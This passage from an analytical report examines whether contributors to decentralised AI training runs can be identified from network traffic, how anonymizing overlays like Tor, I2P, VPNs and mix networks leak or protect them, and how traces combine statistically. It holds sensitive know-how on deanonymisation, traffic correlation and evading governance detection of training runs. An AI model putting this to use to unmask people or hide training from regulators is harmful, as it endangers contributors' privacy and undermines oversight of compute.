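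The traffic averages are the same whether the 70-second figure or the speed limits are right, but the shape of the traffic differs. If the 70-second figure is right, an observer would see a burst of about 4.5 gigabits per second followed by 20 quiet minutes. If the speed limits are right, the peer would spend a third of its time downloading.

### How the rhythm differs between networks

INTELLECT-1, which the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) presents as the first 10-billion-parameter language model trained across the globe, had longer rounds. According to Lidin and colleagues, up to 14 nodes took part, training for about 38 minutes and then exchanging data for 8.3 minutes. They sent every value of the pseudo-gradient at 8 bits, which came to 10 GB. If they passed the data around in a ring, as is usual, each node sent and received about 19 GB per exchange. The model was a seventh the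 size of Covenant-72B, but its peers uploaded more than nine times as much each round.

The table sets these runs beside everyday uses. The everyday figures are typical values from general experience, not results of a study.

| Activity | Upload | Download | Rhythm | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B peer | 2 GB per round | Up to 40 GB per round | Every 21 minutes, day and night | One storage company |
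| INTELLECT-1 peer | About 19 GB per round | About 19 GB per round | Every 46 minutes, day and night | Other peers |
| Agora node | Heavy | Heavy | Almost continuous | Other nodes |
| 4K video | Very little | About 11 GB per hour | Small bursts every few seconds, mostly in the evening | Video company |
| Home backup | Hundreds of GB once, then little | Very little | Often nightly | Storage company |
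| Cloud synchronisation | Varies | Varies | When files change | Storage company |

No single column identifies training. Many other programs run on a timer, including security cameras and scheduled backups, but they more rarely combine uploads of equal size, downloads up to 20 times as large, and no break at night. A provider could still miss the rhythm if its routers report a long connection only once every 30 minutes, as some do by default, because each report would mix the traffic of two rounds.

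The destination of traffic is more informative when peers send data directly to each other than when they send it through storage. An INTELLECT-1 peer exchanged gigabytes with other peers, so its provider could see some of their addresses. If the provider also had a list of the swarm's addresses, perhaps from a crawler, it could look for customers who exchange large amounts of data with several of them. Few other customers would do that, so the provider wouldn't need to recognise a rhythm in the traffic. A Covenant-72B peer's traffic goes to Cloudflare, which also serves a large share of ordinary websites, so the provider would learn almost nothing from the destination.

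A software update can also change the rhythm of the traffic. Sarfi and colleagues tested a variant in which peers share a third of the model at a time, three times as often. Total volume and model quality stayed the same, but each burst was a third of the size. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes a design for training over the public internet in which peers don't have to stop and wait for an exchange, so the quiet periods may disappear.

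Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, produces another traffic pattern. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), contributors' machines download new versions of the whole model, generate answers with it, and send the answers back as files, which are small because they are mostly text. To a provider, this could look like a customer repeatedly downloading large software updates.

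### What classifiers have recognised so far

The closest experiments concern federated learning, in which devices train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server. In *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) tried to tell from encrypted traffic whether the model being trained was a convolutional network, often used for images, or a recurrent network, used for sequences. They ran the server and all the clients on one PC, sometimes with web browsing in the background. A classifier trained on 16 recordings classified all 23 test recordings correctly.

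Even with no errors in 23 attempts, the true error rate could be as high as about 12%. More importantly, that rate only covers confusing one kind of model with another. Every recording contained training, so the experiment couldn't measure how often ordinary traffic looks like training.

The follow-up, *FLARE* (Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), used a more realistic network and recorded the Wi-Fi traffic of a small Nvidia computer, a laptop and a MacBook. When the classifier had been trained on all the model types, it reached an F1 score of at least 98%. When some model types were not in its training data, the best combined score was 91%. In that test it found all the convolutional models, but about 15% of the recordings it labelled as convolutional were something else. This 15% doesn't measure how often the classifier would mislabel ordinary household traffic, because the unfamiliar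 recordings came from other models rather than from activities such as watching films.

*FLARE* also worked best with recordings of four to seven minutes. Its results worsened with longer ones, which included idle periods and several rounds. Covenant-72B's rounds are much longer than those in the experiment. If the exchange takes 70 seconds, a five-minute recording that starts at a random moment has a (300 + 70) / 1,270 ≈ 29% chance of including any part of it. A classifier for such runs would need recordings that last hours.

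A provider's flow records also contain less information than these classifiers used. Shuvo and colleagues call some of their measurements "flow-level", but they calculated them from the size and timing of every packet. *FLINT* (2026), which tries to recognise model types from 5G radio signals, also notes that earlier methods need information about individual packets. Flow records give only totals, which are good enough for estimating volume even when a router counts just one packet in 1,000. A 2 GB upload contains about 1.4 million packets, so the router would count around 1,400 and could estimate the size to within a few per cent. But the records would not show the gaps between packets, which were among the most useful clues in the experiments.

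Researchers have long recognised file-sharing programs in flow records, partly because these programs contact many addresses on unusual ports. A training peer that contacts only a few partners, or just one storage company, wouldn't show that pattern. No one seems to have published a test of whether flow records can distinguish joint training from ordinary household traffic.

### A 1% false-alarm rate among ten million households

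Without a measured rate for encrypted traffic, a rate from a different kind of signal can at least show the scale of the problem. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the repeating rhythm of training in a data centre's electricity use. In simulations where the operator wasn't hiding anything, their method detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It only had to distinguish training from running finished models, which is simpler than distinguishing it from the variety of things people do online at home.

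Suppose a provider applied a traffic classifier that did equally well to ten million households, and all 330 contributor nodes of Pluralis-8B were in different households among them. The second assumption favours the classifier, since a real swarm would be spread over many providers. The classifier would find about 317 of the nodes and wrongly flag 100,000 households. As with the peer lists earlier, the rarity of contributors matters more than the detection rate.

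| False-alarm rate | Households wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 97% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 76% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 24% |

By the rule of three, researchers would need to test a classifier on about 300,000 ordinary households without a single false alarm just to show that it belongs in the last row.

Watching for longer helps if the false alarms are accidents, but many wouldn't be. A household with a camera that uploads every 20 minutes would look suspicious every day. Matching the traffic against the rounds that a peer missed, as described earlier, would rule out the camera. (Matching the timing of traffic at two points is also a well-known attack on Tor.)

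A provider could also filter by total volume. Agora's developers give two estimates of the speed a node needs. A node that used the lower one, 113 Mb/s, all day would transfer about 1.2 terabytes, more than the average US household uses in a month. But if just one household in 10,000 moved a terabyte in a day for some other reason, the provider would make three wrong flags for every right one (the third row of the table). It would then need further evidence, such as contact with known peers.

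Covenant-72B participants are unlikely to be in households. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that a server with eight B200 GPUs draws about 18 kilowatts including cooling, compared with 1.2 kilowatts for the average American home, and considers sites of roughly this kind in homes very unlikely. A home internet connection would also be a problem, because at the average US speeds Rahman gives (310 Mb/s down and 57 Mb/s up), each round's downloads would take about 17 minutes.

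Traffic of 250 Mb/s is normal in a data centre. But a hosting company has far fewer customers with eight B200s than an internet provider has households, so the same classifier would raise far fewer false alarms there. Even before it looks at any traffic, the company also knows which customers rent such servers.

### The dispute over network-level detection

The debate over whether authorities could detect training from network data is mostly about large developers who split a run to avoid regulation. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) propose a method that first sorts jobs at cloud companies by total computation, speed and the bandwidth between machines. A job that exceeds all three thresholds counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as potential training. The method then looks for such jobs that run at the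 same time and exchange a lot of data, and adds up their computation. If the total is above the legal limit, someone inspects the customer.

They argue that this would work even if new training methods cut communication a thousandfold, because training a very large model would still require exchanging a noticeable amount of data at regular intervals. They say the method fails if the parts of a run can train almost independently.

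*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* treats low-communication training as the main threat to the related idea of preventing large training runs by limiting the bandwidth between chips. In the low-communication training of Covenant-72B, peers averaged 250 Mb/s. Rahman gives 400 Gb/s or more as standard for connections in modern data centres, which is at least 1,600 times as much.

Seferis and Fist's case depends on cooperation that mostly doesn't exist yet. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest runs, and that these companies verify their customers and report large jobs to one another or to a regulator. Suppose a run uses 20 servers at seven hosting companies. Each company sees about three servers exchanging data with outside addresses, but doesn't know what the machines at those addresses are doing. Only someone with all seven companies' records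 could reconstruct the whole run. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that customer checks and workload monitoring weren't developing fast enough, and that developers could probably mask their communication patterns.

The two papers disagree less on technical points than their conclusions suggest. If records are shared, Seferis and Fist's method would probably catch a careless developer of a very large model, but otherwise Kryś and colleagues' objection holds. Rahman is more pessimistic and expects traffic monitoring alone to fail against a determined, technically skilled developer.

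Even with full cooperation, Seferis and Fist's method would probably miss today's volunteer and paid networks. They suggest sorting jobs with a threshold of 10^24 operations, about twice the computation of the whole Covenant-72B run. A single peer is also dozens of times slower than the speed they look for. In addition, the method examines one customer's jobs at a time, while the peers in a decentralised run belong to many customers. A regulator could lower the thresholds and compare customers, but would then have to inspect many more innocent customers.

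Most contributors to an open run, however, aren't hiding. They use the project's standard software, so their traffic has whatever rhythm its developers chose, and anyone can work out that rhythm from the published code. Even if Rahman's doubts about catching a determined developer are justified, an ordinary contributor has little protection from a provider or state that already has a reason to examine their connection.

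## How far anonymizing overlays protect contributors

An anonymizing overlay sends a peer's traffic through other computers, so the other peers in the training run don't see its IP address and its internet provider doesn't see which peers it trains with. This works only if the training software sends everything through the overlay and the overlay is fast enough for the training run.

Nobody seems to have published a test of a training peer on any of these anonymizing networks. The evidence on leaks below comes from BitTorrent, and the evidence on traffic matching comes from web browsing and hidden websites. Most of the speeds come from reviews or the networks' own descriptions, and the comparisons with training are calculations.

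### How each overlay separates sender from recipient

A VPN (virtual private network) is the simplest kind of anonymizing overlay. The contributor's computer sends encrypted traffic to a company's server, which passes it on under the server's IP address. Other peers see an address that many customers share, and the internet provider sees only a connection to the VPN company. The company sees both ends and usually has the customer's email address and payment details, so the contributor has to trust its promise not to keep records. According to *MEGA VPN VPN Review* (2025), MEGA VPN doesn't keep BitTorrent users anonymous, and some have reported receiving copyright notices.

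Tor splits this information among three volunteer-run relays. The user's software wraps each message in three layers of encryption, and each relay removes one. The entry relay, or guard, has the user's IP address but not the destination. The exit relay has the destination but not the user's address, and the middle relay has neither. The user has to trust that nobody can watch both ends. *InstantCoFFEA* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts the network at about 10,000 relays and 3 million users a day. Tor also offers onion services, which are servers that sit behind relays too, so visitors don't learn their IP addresses either.

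An exit relay can also tamper with the traffic passing through it. In October 2026, attackers took over more than 300 exit relays to intercept SSH connections, the usual way of logging in to a rented server, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijacked Over 300 Tor Exit Relays to Intercept SSH Connections* (2026). They stole passwords from users who accepted a changed host key, the key that identifies the server. Cimpanu (2026), in *Hacker hijacks 10% of Tor exit nodes*, reports that the attackers controlled more than a tenth of all exits.

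I2P uses one-way tunnels, normally of three computers each. A message goes through the sender's outbound tunnel and the recipient's inbound tunnel, and the reply takes a different route. By I2P's own description, a round trip involves 12 computers. According to *Bridging the Epistemic Gap in the Invisible Internet* (2026), the separate tunnels better resist some kinds of traffic matching but use more resources. The tunnels don't rule out matching, since *Time will Tell* (2025) describes a large-scale method for de-anonymising hidden I2P services. I2P's users pass on one another's traffic, and a shared directory holds their contact details, so an observer can easily find out that a household runs I2P but would find it harder to learn why. Traffic normally stays inside I2P only if both peers use it.

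A mix network also delays and reorders the messages. Older designs took hours to deliver them, but *Are we collaborative yet?* (Davitt, Ristea and Murdoch, 2026) reports that newer ones take seconds. In the commercial network Nym, each packet passes through an entry gateway, three mix nodes and an exit gateway, and each mix node holds it for a random time averaging 15 milliseconds. The user's computer sends a packet about every 20 milliseconds, and sends a decoy when it has no data waiting. All packets are the same size, so an idle user should look the same as a busy one.

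| Overlay | Who knows the contributor's IP address | Who knows the destination | What the internet provider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | The VPN company | The VPN company | A connection to the company, with its volume and timing |
| Tor | The entry relay | The exit relay | A connection to the entry relay, with its volume and timing |
| I2P | Neighbouring nodes and readers of the directory, without knowing the purpose | No single node | Connections to many I2P nodes |
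| Mix network | The entry gateway | The exit gateway | A steady stream that includes decoys |

The anonymity set of a contributor who trains over Tor with eight data-centre GPUs is much smaller than Tor's 3 million users, because few of them own that hardware. The list of exit relays is public, so the other peers can tell that this peer uses Tor. If it is the only one in a swarm of 24 to do so, they can also recognise it when it comes back under a new key.

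### IP addresses inside BitTorrent traffic

A research group in France ran six Tor exit relays for 23 days in January and February 2010 to look for the real IP addresses of BitTorrent users. The group could get the addresses from BitTorrent without breaking Tor's encryption.

The simplest method was to read the messages that BitTorrent programs send to trackers through Tor. These messages may include the user's IP address, and Tor delivers them unchanged. For *Compromising Tor Anonymity Exploiting P2P Information Leakage* (2010), Manils, Chaabane and colleagues captured about 200,000 such messages, which contained 3,698 different public IP addresses. They had not checked whether these addresses were correct and left them out of their totals.

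On one of the six relays, the researchers also added the address of a peer they controlled to the peer lists that trackers sent back. More than 70% of the users sent only their tracker requests through Tor and downloaded over their normal connections, perhaps because Tor was slow. Their programs therefore connected directly to the planted peer, which exposed 2,240 addresses.

The distributed hash table (DHT) exposed 6,151 addresses. It uses UDP, but Tor carries only TCP connections. When a BitTorrent program failed to reach the DHT through Tor, it used the ordinary connection and published the user's real address. The researchers identified the user's DHT entry by its port number, which also appeared in the messages sent through Tor. This was fairly reliable, because in a swarm of 1,000 peers with random port numbers, the chance that another peer has the same port is about 1.5%, and 90% of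 the swarms were smaller.

*De-anonymizing BitTorrent Users on Tor* (Le Blond, Manils and colleagues, 2010) reports tracing close to 9,000 IP addresses, and the same group's *One Bad Apple Spoils the Bunch* (2011) reports 10,000. The later paper also measured how tracing a user's BitTorrent traffic exposes their other programs. Tor sends several of a user's connections through the same three relays, so someone running the exit relay who traces one connection can identify the source of the others. For every 100 BitTorrent connections, the researchers could attribute another 193 connections to a known address, including some web browsing. BitTorrent's peer IDs also let them link connections that took different routes.

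### Which of these leaks could recur in training

Training software could easily repeat the first leak. Agora's nodes announce their addresses in a DHT, Iroh's tickets normally contain node addresses, and Bittensor's serve_axon writes them to a blockchain. An overlay changes a packet's source address, but not an address inside the message or one already recorded on the blockchain.

Whether a program reveals its real address depends largely on how it learns that address. In another type of BitTorrent message that Manils and colleagues captured, 67% of the addresses belonged to Tor exit relays. They suspected that these programs had looked up their address on an outside website through Tor and got the exit relay's address instead. A program that reads the address from the computer's network settings would be more likely to include the real one.

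Tor's lack of UDP support also remains a problem. *On the Effectiveness of NetFlow-Based Deanonymization of Tor Onion Services* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) still describes Tor as a network for TCP-based applications, and a Tor Project design document treats UDP as a future addition. Iroh, the library that Psyche uses, makes its direct connections over UDP. If such a program can't send UDP through Tor, it may fail, go through a relay, or use the ordinary connection, as BitTorrent did. The contributor might not notice, because training would continue.

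Encryption has made it much harder to tamper with peer lists. BitTorrent's trackers sent theirs unencrypted, whereas Psyche's peers dial one another by public key and its participant list is on a blockchain. But anyone can join an open network, so an observer can get on the list without tampering with it. A contributor who used Tor for blockchain transactions but trained over an ordinary connection would be in the same position as the 70%.

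Tor Browser now uses separate circuits for different websites, which makes it harder to use one traced connection to identify a user's others. This doesn't help a training peer that signs everything with the same key, since the key links its connections whichever relays they use.

Covenant-72B's design would have leaked the least, because its peers had no need to exchange addresses and Tor can carry ordinary web transfers to and from a storage company.

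Even software built for privacy can still leak information outside the anonymizing network. Antipov (2026) reports in *Луковая маршрутизация не спасла. Tor Browser заставили выдать настоящий IP-адрес пользователя* that in November 2026, researchers got Tor Browser to reveal a user's real IP address without attacking the Tor network. Training software has been examined for such leaks far less than Tor Browser has.

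### Matching traffic at both ends

Encryption hides a message's contents, but on Tor the timing and volume of traffic stay much the same from one end to the other. An observer who sees traffic enter at a guard and leave at an exit can compare the patterns. Tor's designers accepted this weakness from the start because the delays needed to prevent it would slow browsing.

In the laboratory, Hong and colleagues tested their method for matching the two ends of a Tor connection on recorded website visits. It scored 0.96, where 1 means finding every true pair with no false matches. Every connection at one end had a partner at the other in that test. They then simulated an attacker whose relays supply about 1% of Tor's bandwidth. In ten minutes, this attacker would see 13,889 connections enter Tor and 36,300 leave, but only 352 pairs would be two ends of the same connection. The method's score fell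 to 0.53 in this simulation.

The drop comes from the number of possible pairs, which is

13,889 × 36,300 ≈ 504 million.

A method that wrongly matched just one pair in a million would produce about 504 false matches, more than the number of true ones.

Some observers see far more than this attacker. The attacker's relays would cover both ends of 0.024% of all connections, but an internet exchange in Amsterdam, where many networks hand traffic to one another, would be on the path at both ends of 12.9%. *Who Carries Tor?* (Wang and Cho, 2026) found that a few networks carry much of Tor's traffic. One of them, SURF, passed 50% in 2024 on the paper's measure of how much exit-side traffic depends on a single network.

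Other work has made the observer's task easier. *RECTor* (Wu, Divakaran and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that works with incomplete or noisy recordings. *ActiveFlowMark* (2026) covers attackers who deliberately vary a connection's speed and look for the same variation at the other end, though it warns against concluding that all Tor traffic is equally vulnerable. Tor can now make observation harder by splitting a connection over two circuits, so an entry relay may see only part of the pattern. But the internet provider still sees the user's whole link, as *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) points out.

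The study by Lee and colleagues is the most relevant to training because it used only the coarse flow records that providers already keep. For an hour, they alternated one-minute downloads from their own onion service with one-minute pauses. They then searched for that pattern among 12,041 traffic records, each containing per-minute packet counts based on a sample of one packet in 1,000. They picked the right record in all 97 attempts, but the attempts overlapped and came from only three recordings, so they are weaker evidence than 97 independent tests. The weakest true match had a correlation of 0.72, only slightly above the strongest false match at 0.68. Among millions of candidates, some false matches would probably score higher.

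A training peer's traffic has a rhythm even if an attacker does nothing to create one. In another of their attacks, Lee and colleagues sent the onion service no traffic and compared flow records with a public signal of how busy it was. The upload times in Covenant-72B's storage buckets would be a similar public signal, even if a peer used Tor so that its provider saw the bursts go to an entry relay instead of Cloudflare.

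False matches would also protect this contributor less than they protect ordinary Tor users. An observer would need to consider only the customers who send large amounts of data through Tor day and night, and there can't be many of those.

### The German investigations

In September 2024, German journalists reported that police had identified Tor users through timing analysis during an investigation of a child abuse platform. Linow and Muno (2024) explain in *Dark web* that this meant monitoring relays and tracing transmissions through them, by size, to a user's IP address.

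Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, reviewed some of the case documents and lists the findings on marx.wtf. Four measures succeeded in one investigation, two of them against users of Ricochet, a messenger that runs over onion services. Once the police knew which entry relay a suspect used, a court in Frankfurt ordered the internet provider Telefónica to report every customer who connected to that relay. The order allowed this for up to three months, but a few days were enough. Marx argues that this kind of search has no legal basis in Germany.

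The Tor Project's reply, *Is Tor still safe to use?* (isabela and pavel, 2024), attributed the case to an old version of Ricochet. An attacker could make it build many circuits until one passed through the attacker's own relay, next to the suspect's guard. Tor has since added a protection called Vanguards, which makes guards harder to find this way. However, the Tor Project hadn't been given the documents, and Marx's list includes ordinary onion services as well as Ricochet. The Tor Project later said it couldn't confirm whether the affected onion service had Vanguards, but thought it probably didn't.

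Marx's account is the stronger evidence on what was affected because he had seen some of the documents. Both sides agree there was no sign of a flaw in Tor Browser. Marx told Linow and Muno that he saw no evidence of a risk to people who only browse.

A training peer is more like the onion services in these cases than like a person browsing, because it stays online for days or weeks. isabela and pavel write that users with short connections are less vulnerable to timing analysis. If peers ran as onion services so that others could connect to them, an attacker could contact them at will, as Lee and colleagues did. Vanguards would make it harder to find a peer's entry relay, but Tor does not stop a provider from listing the customers who connect to a relay that the police have already found.

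### Whether a training run fits through an overlay

In each 21-minute round, a Covenant-72B peer sent 2 GB and received up to 40 GB, which required an average of 12.5 Mb/s up and 250 Mb/s down. Only a VPN comes close to carrying this much traffic. *NordVPN vs Mullvad*, a comparison by the review site RTINGS, measured uploads of 274 and 309 Mb/s on lines of about 1,000 Mb/s.

According to I2P's website, a tunnel carries 20 to 50 kilobytes per second and a user can have six in each direction, which limits a user to about 300 kilobytes per second, or 2.4 Mb/s. Nym says its mix network normally runs at about 1 Mb/s, and TechRadar measured 0.87 Mb/s in its *NymVPN review*. The protection itself causes the limit, because a computer that sends packets at a fixed rate can't speed up when it has more data. Nym now lets users change the rate, though doing so reduces their anonymity somewhat. It also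 has a faster mode that uses two servers without the mixing, in which TechRadar measured 60 Mb/s down and 17 up. Nym staff promise 200 to 300 Mb/s in that mode with good servers (nym-product, 2025, in *NymVPN (Nym)*).

No one seems to have published measurements of transfers this large over Tor. Tor Metrics' *Performance* calculates speed from the fifth megabyte of test downloads, which is a poor guide to the speed of a 40 GB transfer. Tor's old design limited a single download to about 500 kilobytes per second (4 Mb/s), according to the Tor Project's proposal for the congestion control that has since replaced it. Relay capacity still limits speed. By Hong and colleagues' figures, 2,000 megabytes per second is 1.05% of Tor's bandwidth, so the whole network has about 1,500 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or roughly 150 Mb/s per relay. Tor favours faster relays, but millions of users share them.

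| Overlay | Speed used | Time to send 2 GB | Time to receive 40 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN, if downloads are as fast as uploads | 274 Mb/s | 1 minute | 19 minutes |
| Tor, if one user had an average relay's whole bandwidth | 150 Mb/s | 2 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Nym's two-server mode | 17 Mb/s up, 60 down | 16 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| I2P | 2.4 Mb/s | 1.9 hours | 37 hours |
| Nym's mix network | 0.87 Mb/s | 5 hours | 4 days |

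The overlays that hide the most are the furthest from usable. Even over the VPN, downloading would take nearly the whole round, so the peer would have to keep training while it downloaded.

The upload alone is a much smaller problem, and it is the part that identifies the contributor, because it goes into a bucket under the peer's key. A peer that sent only its uploads through Tor would keep the link between that key and its IP address out of the storage company's connection logs. But the company would still see the real address download the selected updates every 21 minutes. Few machines other than the run's peers and validators would do that, so the address would belong to one of a few dozen candidates. The rounds each machine missed could then narrow them down.

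Runs with smaller models or less frequent exchanges need much less. The next table assumes the same compression, number of selected updates and time per training step as in Covenant-72B.

| Model size and steps between exchanges | Average upload | Average download |
|---|---|---|
| 72 billion parameters, 30 steps | 12.5 Mb/s | 250 Mb/s |
| 8 billion parameters, 30 steps | 1.4 Mb/s | 28 Mb/s |
| 72 billion parameters, 500 steps | 0.8 Mb/s | 16 Mb/s |
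| 8 billion parameters, 500 steps | 0.09 Mb/s | 1.8 Mb/s |

Only the last of these would fit through I2P, and Nym's mix network could carry about half of that case's download. The experiments with 500 steps that Epoch AI reviewed lost little quality, but they may not have used compression as strong as Covenant-72B's. Tor might carry the two middle cases under favorable conditions.

Reinforcement learning suits overlays better, because the contributor sends back only text. A thousand answers of 10,000 tokens each come to about 40 MB, which would take six minutes to send over Nym's mix network. Downloading an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter (16 GB) would take 41 hours on the same network. The contributor could instead download the model over an ordinary connection, which is only weak evidence of taking part if anyone can download it. The evidence is stronger if the same address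 downloads every new version within minutes.

Networks that split the model across machines are the worst fit for anonymizing overlays. Agora's nodes need at least 113 Mb/s almost continuously, and each has to accept incoming connections. On I2P, confirmation that a message has arrived usually takes one to three seconds to reach the sender, so the machines would spend most of their time waiting for one another.

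### The load on volunteers' relays

Every byte that a Tor user sends or receives passes through three relays and uses bandwidth on each. If all 24 peers of a run like Covenant-72B used Tor for everything, the load would be

24 × 262.5 Mb/s × 3 ≈ 19 Gb/s,

or about 1.2% of Tor's total bandwidth, for 24 of its 3 million daily users. Sending only the uploads through Tor would take about 0.06%.

1aeo-metrics' *View Relay "artikel5ev42"* records 64 terabytes in a month for one fairly fast exit relay. A single peer downloading at 250 Mb/s would receive about 81 terabytes in a month.

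File sharing caused the same conflict. Le Blond and colleagues found that BitTorrent made up more than 40% of Tor's traffic by volume, and the Tor Project discouraged running BitTorrent over Tor because of the load. An earlier plan, *Performance Improvements on Tor* (2009), has a chapter on users who "add way too much load" and considers slowing down certain protocols.

Tor's relays currently have little spare capacity. Nothing to Hide's *Tor relays* reports severe performance problems in late 2025 at an organisation with 294 relays. *Tor Updates DoS Defenses Again as Relay Attacks Continue* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a flood of hostile traffic was straining the volunteers' relays in November 2026, and *Tor hit by major DDoS attack, forced to release emergency update* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that users complained of slow and unresponsive connections.

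### What an overlay leaves in place

A contributor who rents a server could use an overlay to hide only the log-ins, which need very little bandwidth. In the earlier example of a payer and an operator, the hosting company would record the addresses of Tor exit relays instead of the operator's home address. A state could then no longer use the host's log-in records to identify the operator's internet provider. The host would still have the payer's card details and invoices, and the other peers would still see the server's address.

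Payments also stay visible on the ledger, even when the contributor sends them through Tor. Privacy-preserving coins may not fully hide them either. Clubic's *La police affirme avoir trouvé comment remonter des paiements en Monero* (2026) reports that Norwegian police say they can trace some Monero payments. Their method led to the arrest in June 2026 of 28 men suspected of paying for access to dark-web forums.

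An overlay doesn't change account logins or a chip's permanent identifier, so a storage company can still identify its customer and a verifier can still identify the chip. Targon accepts a server's attestations from only one address, so it would shut out a server whose traffic kept leaving Tor through different exit relays.

An overlay also doesn't stop a work record from building up under a peer's key, and using one can add to that record. If a peer misses rounds mainly on days when Tor is slow, an observer could infer that it trains over Tor, and a provider could look for it among the customers who connect to entry relays.

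## Combining the traces in three worked cases

A missed round, a time zone or an email login rarely identifies a contributor on its own, but each can rule out some candidates. To combine such traces, an assessor has to work out how many candidates remain and whether the traces are independent of each other.

The methods below come from research on anonymous messaging and from forensic statistics. Nobody seems to have tested them on a training network, so the three contributors and the strengths of the traces are invented.

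### Measuring an anonymity set in bits

If N candidates are equally likely, the size of the anonymity set in bits is log2 N. Each bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates, so 16 candidates give 4 bits. Covenant-72B's average of 24.4 active peers gives about 4.6 bits, and a hypothetical swarm of 10,000 gives about 13.3. The larger swarm has around 400 times as many peers, but an observer would need only about nine more answers to single one out.

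The size also depends on what the observer already knows. An observer who knows only that a peer took part in Covenant-72B at some point has at least 70 peer IDs to consider (6.1 bits). An observer who knows that the peer's work went into the model in a particular round has an average of 16.9 selected peers to consider (4.1 bits), based on Lidin and colleagues' figures.

Candidates are seldom equally likely. Serjantov and Danezis, in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, therefore proposed using entropy,

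H = −Σ p_i log2 p_i,

where p_i is the probability that candidate i acted. They interpret H as the number of bits an attacker still needs to identify the person. In their example, a message has three possible senders. If all three are equally likely, H is 1.585 bits. Watching the traffic changes the probabilities to 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4, which gives 1.561 bits. An attacker who also knows the longest route a message can take gets 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, or 1.5 bits. A simple count would have stayed at three throughout.

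Díaz, Seys and colleagues (2002), in *Towards measuring anonymity*, divide H by log2 N to get a score between 0 and 1, so that systems of different sizes can be compared. Two equally likely candidates score 1, as would 10,000, so a high score is not reassuring unless the number of candidates is also given. Díaz and colleagues also stress that a score applies only to a stated attacker. For example, a contributor might have 4.6 bits of anonymity against a reader of the blockchain and none against the hosting company.

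Entropy can also be high when there is a strong suspect. Suppose one of 24 peers has a 50% probability and the other 23 share the rest equally. H is then 3.26 bits, the same as for about ten equally likely candidates, yet the observer's best guess is right half the time. An assessment should therefore give the leading candidate's probability as well as the entropy.

### How evidence adds up

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a trace points to a candidate. It is the probability of seeing the trace if the candidate is the contributor, divided by the probability of seeing it if someone else is. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) gives the rule for using it:

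new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds.

The fallacy in the title is to treat the rarity of a trace as the probability that the suspect is innocent. Slooten and Meester (2012), in *Forensic identification*, recall a Californian trial from 1968 in which the prosecution estimated that only one couple in 12 million would match the witnesses' description. The jury convicted the couple, and the verdict was later overturned because of the statistical reasoning. If N other people could have acted, all equally likely at the start, and a share p of them would match by chance, the probability that a matching suspect is the right one is

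1 / (1 + Np).

With 12 million other possible couples, that would have been only 50%. The next table applies the formula to traces that each fit one peer in 20, so each has a likelihood ratio of 20.

| Matching traces, if independent | Probability in a swarm of 24 | Probability in a swarm of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | 0.2% |
| Two | 95% | 4% |
| Three | 99.7% | 44% |

So weak traces can identify someone in a small swarm quite quickly. Experiments with other data also show that identification is easier in smaller groups. *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust* (2024) matched households' electricity records after their pseudonyms had changed, and the success rate fell as the number of candidates grew from 2 to 67,309.

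### When two traces are really one

Multiplying likelihood ratios is only safe if the traces are independent. Suppose a blockchain record and a public dashboard both show the same IP address for a peer, and the dashboard copies its data from the chain. Counting both would raise the probability from 47% to 95% in the smaller swarm, but the dashboard adds no evidence, because if the peer registered a stranger's address, both sources will show it.

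*A defense of Columbo* (2010) recommends treating correlated traces as one joint piece of evidence, so the assessor asks how probable the whole combination is under each explanation. But ignoring a connection between traces doesn't always exaggerate the evidence. In a DNA example in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025), multiplying the separate ratios gives 163, while the exact calculation gives 302, so an assessor can't treat the multiplied figure as an upper limit.

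A British police force ran into this problem while investigating child abuse, according to the *Report of the Interception of Communications Commissioner* from IOCCO, which then oversaw such requests. To reduce the risk of error, the force traced the same IP address twice, for two separate acts. Both traces gave the same name and address, and officers arrested the home owner at work. But the company that sold the broadband had recorded the wrong house number when the customer signed up. The second trace could catch a typing error in the request, but not an error in the customer record that both traces relied on.

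This kind of mistake is typical of computer evidence. SWGDE, a US working group on digital evidence, explains in *Establishing Confidence in Digital and Multimedia Evidence Forensic Results* that digital forensics is far more prone to systematic errors than to random ones.

### Three invented contributors

The first contributor is a hobbyist with one gaming GPU who joins a network like RL Swarm by email. The second is a firm that rents three eight-GPU servers for a run like Covenant-72B and is paid in tokens. The third is an unpaid volunteer who connects over Tor, without an account, to generate answers for a reinforcement-learning run. The table uses the four levels described at the start: endpoint, host, account holder and decision-maker.

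| | Hobbyist | Firm | Volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main traces | Home IP address, peer ID, email login | Hotkeys, coldkey, rewards, storage account, server rental | Exit relay's address, peer ID, hours of activity |
| Who holds them | Fellow peers, login company, internet provider | Readers of the ledger, storage company, host, exchange | Fellow peers; the internet provider sees only Tor traffic |
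| Level a stranger can reach | Endpoint and internet provider | None; only the keys of an unnamed owner | None; only the exit relay |
| Level a state can usually reach | Account holder | Account holder, sometimes decision-maker | Often none |
| Likeliest error | Naming the subscriber when another resident runs the peer | Naming the firm when its customer runs the peers | Naming the exit relay's operator |
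| Record that would settle it | The peer's private key on a computer that only one resident uses | Server log-ins and contracts showing who installed and controlled the hotkeys | The peer's private key and training logs on the volunteer's computer |
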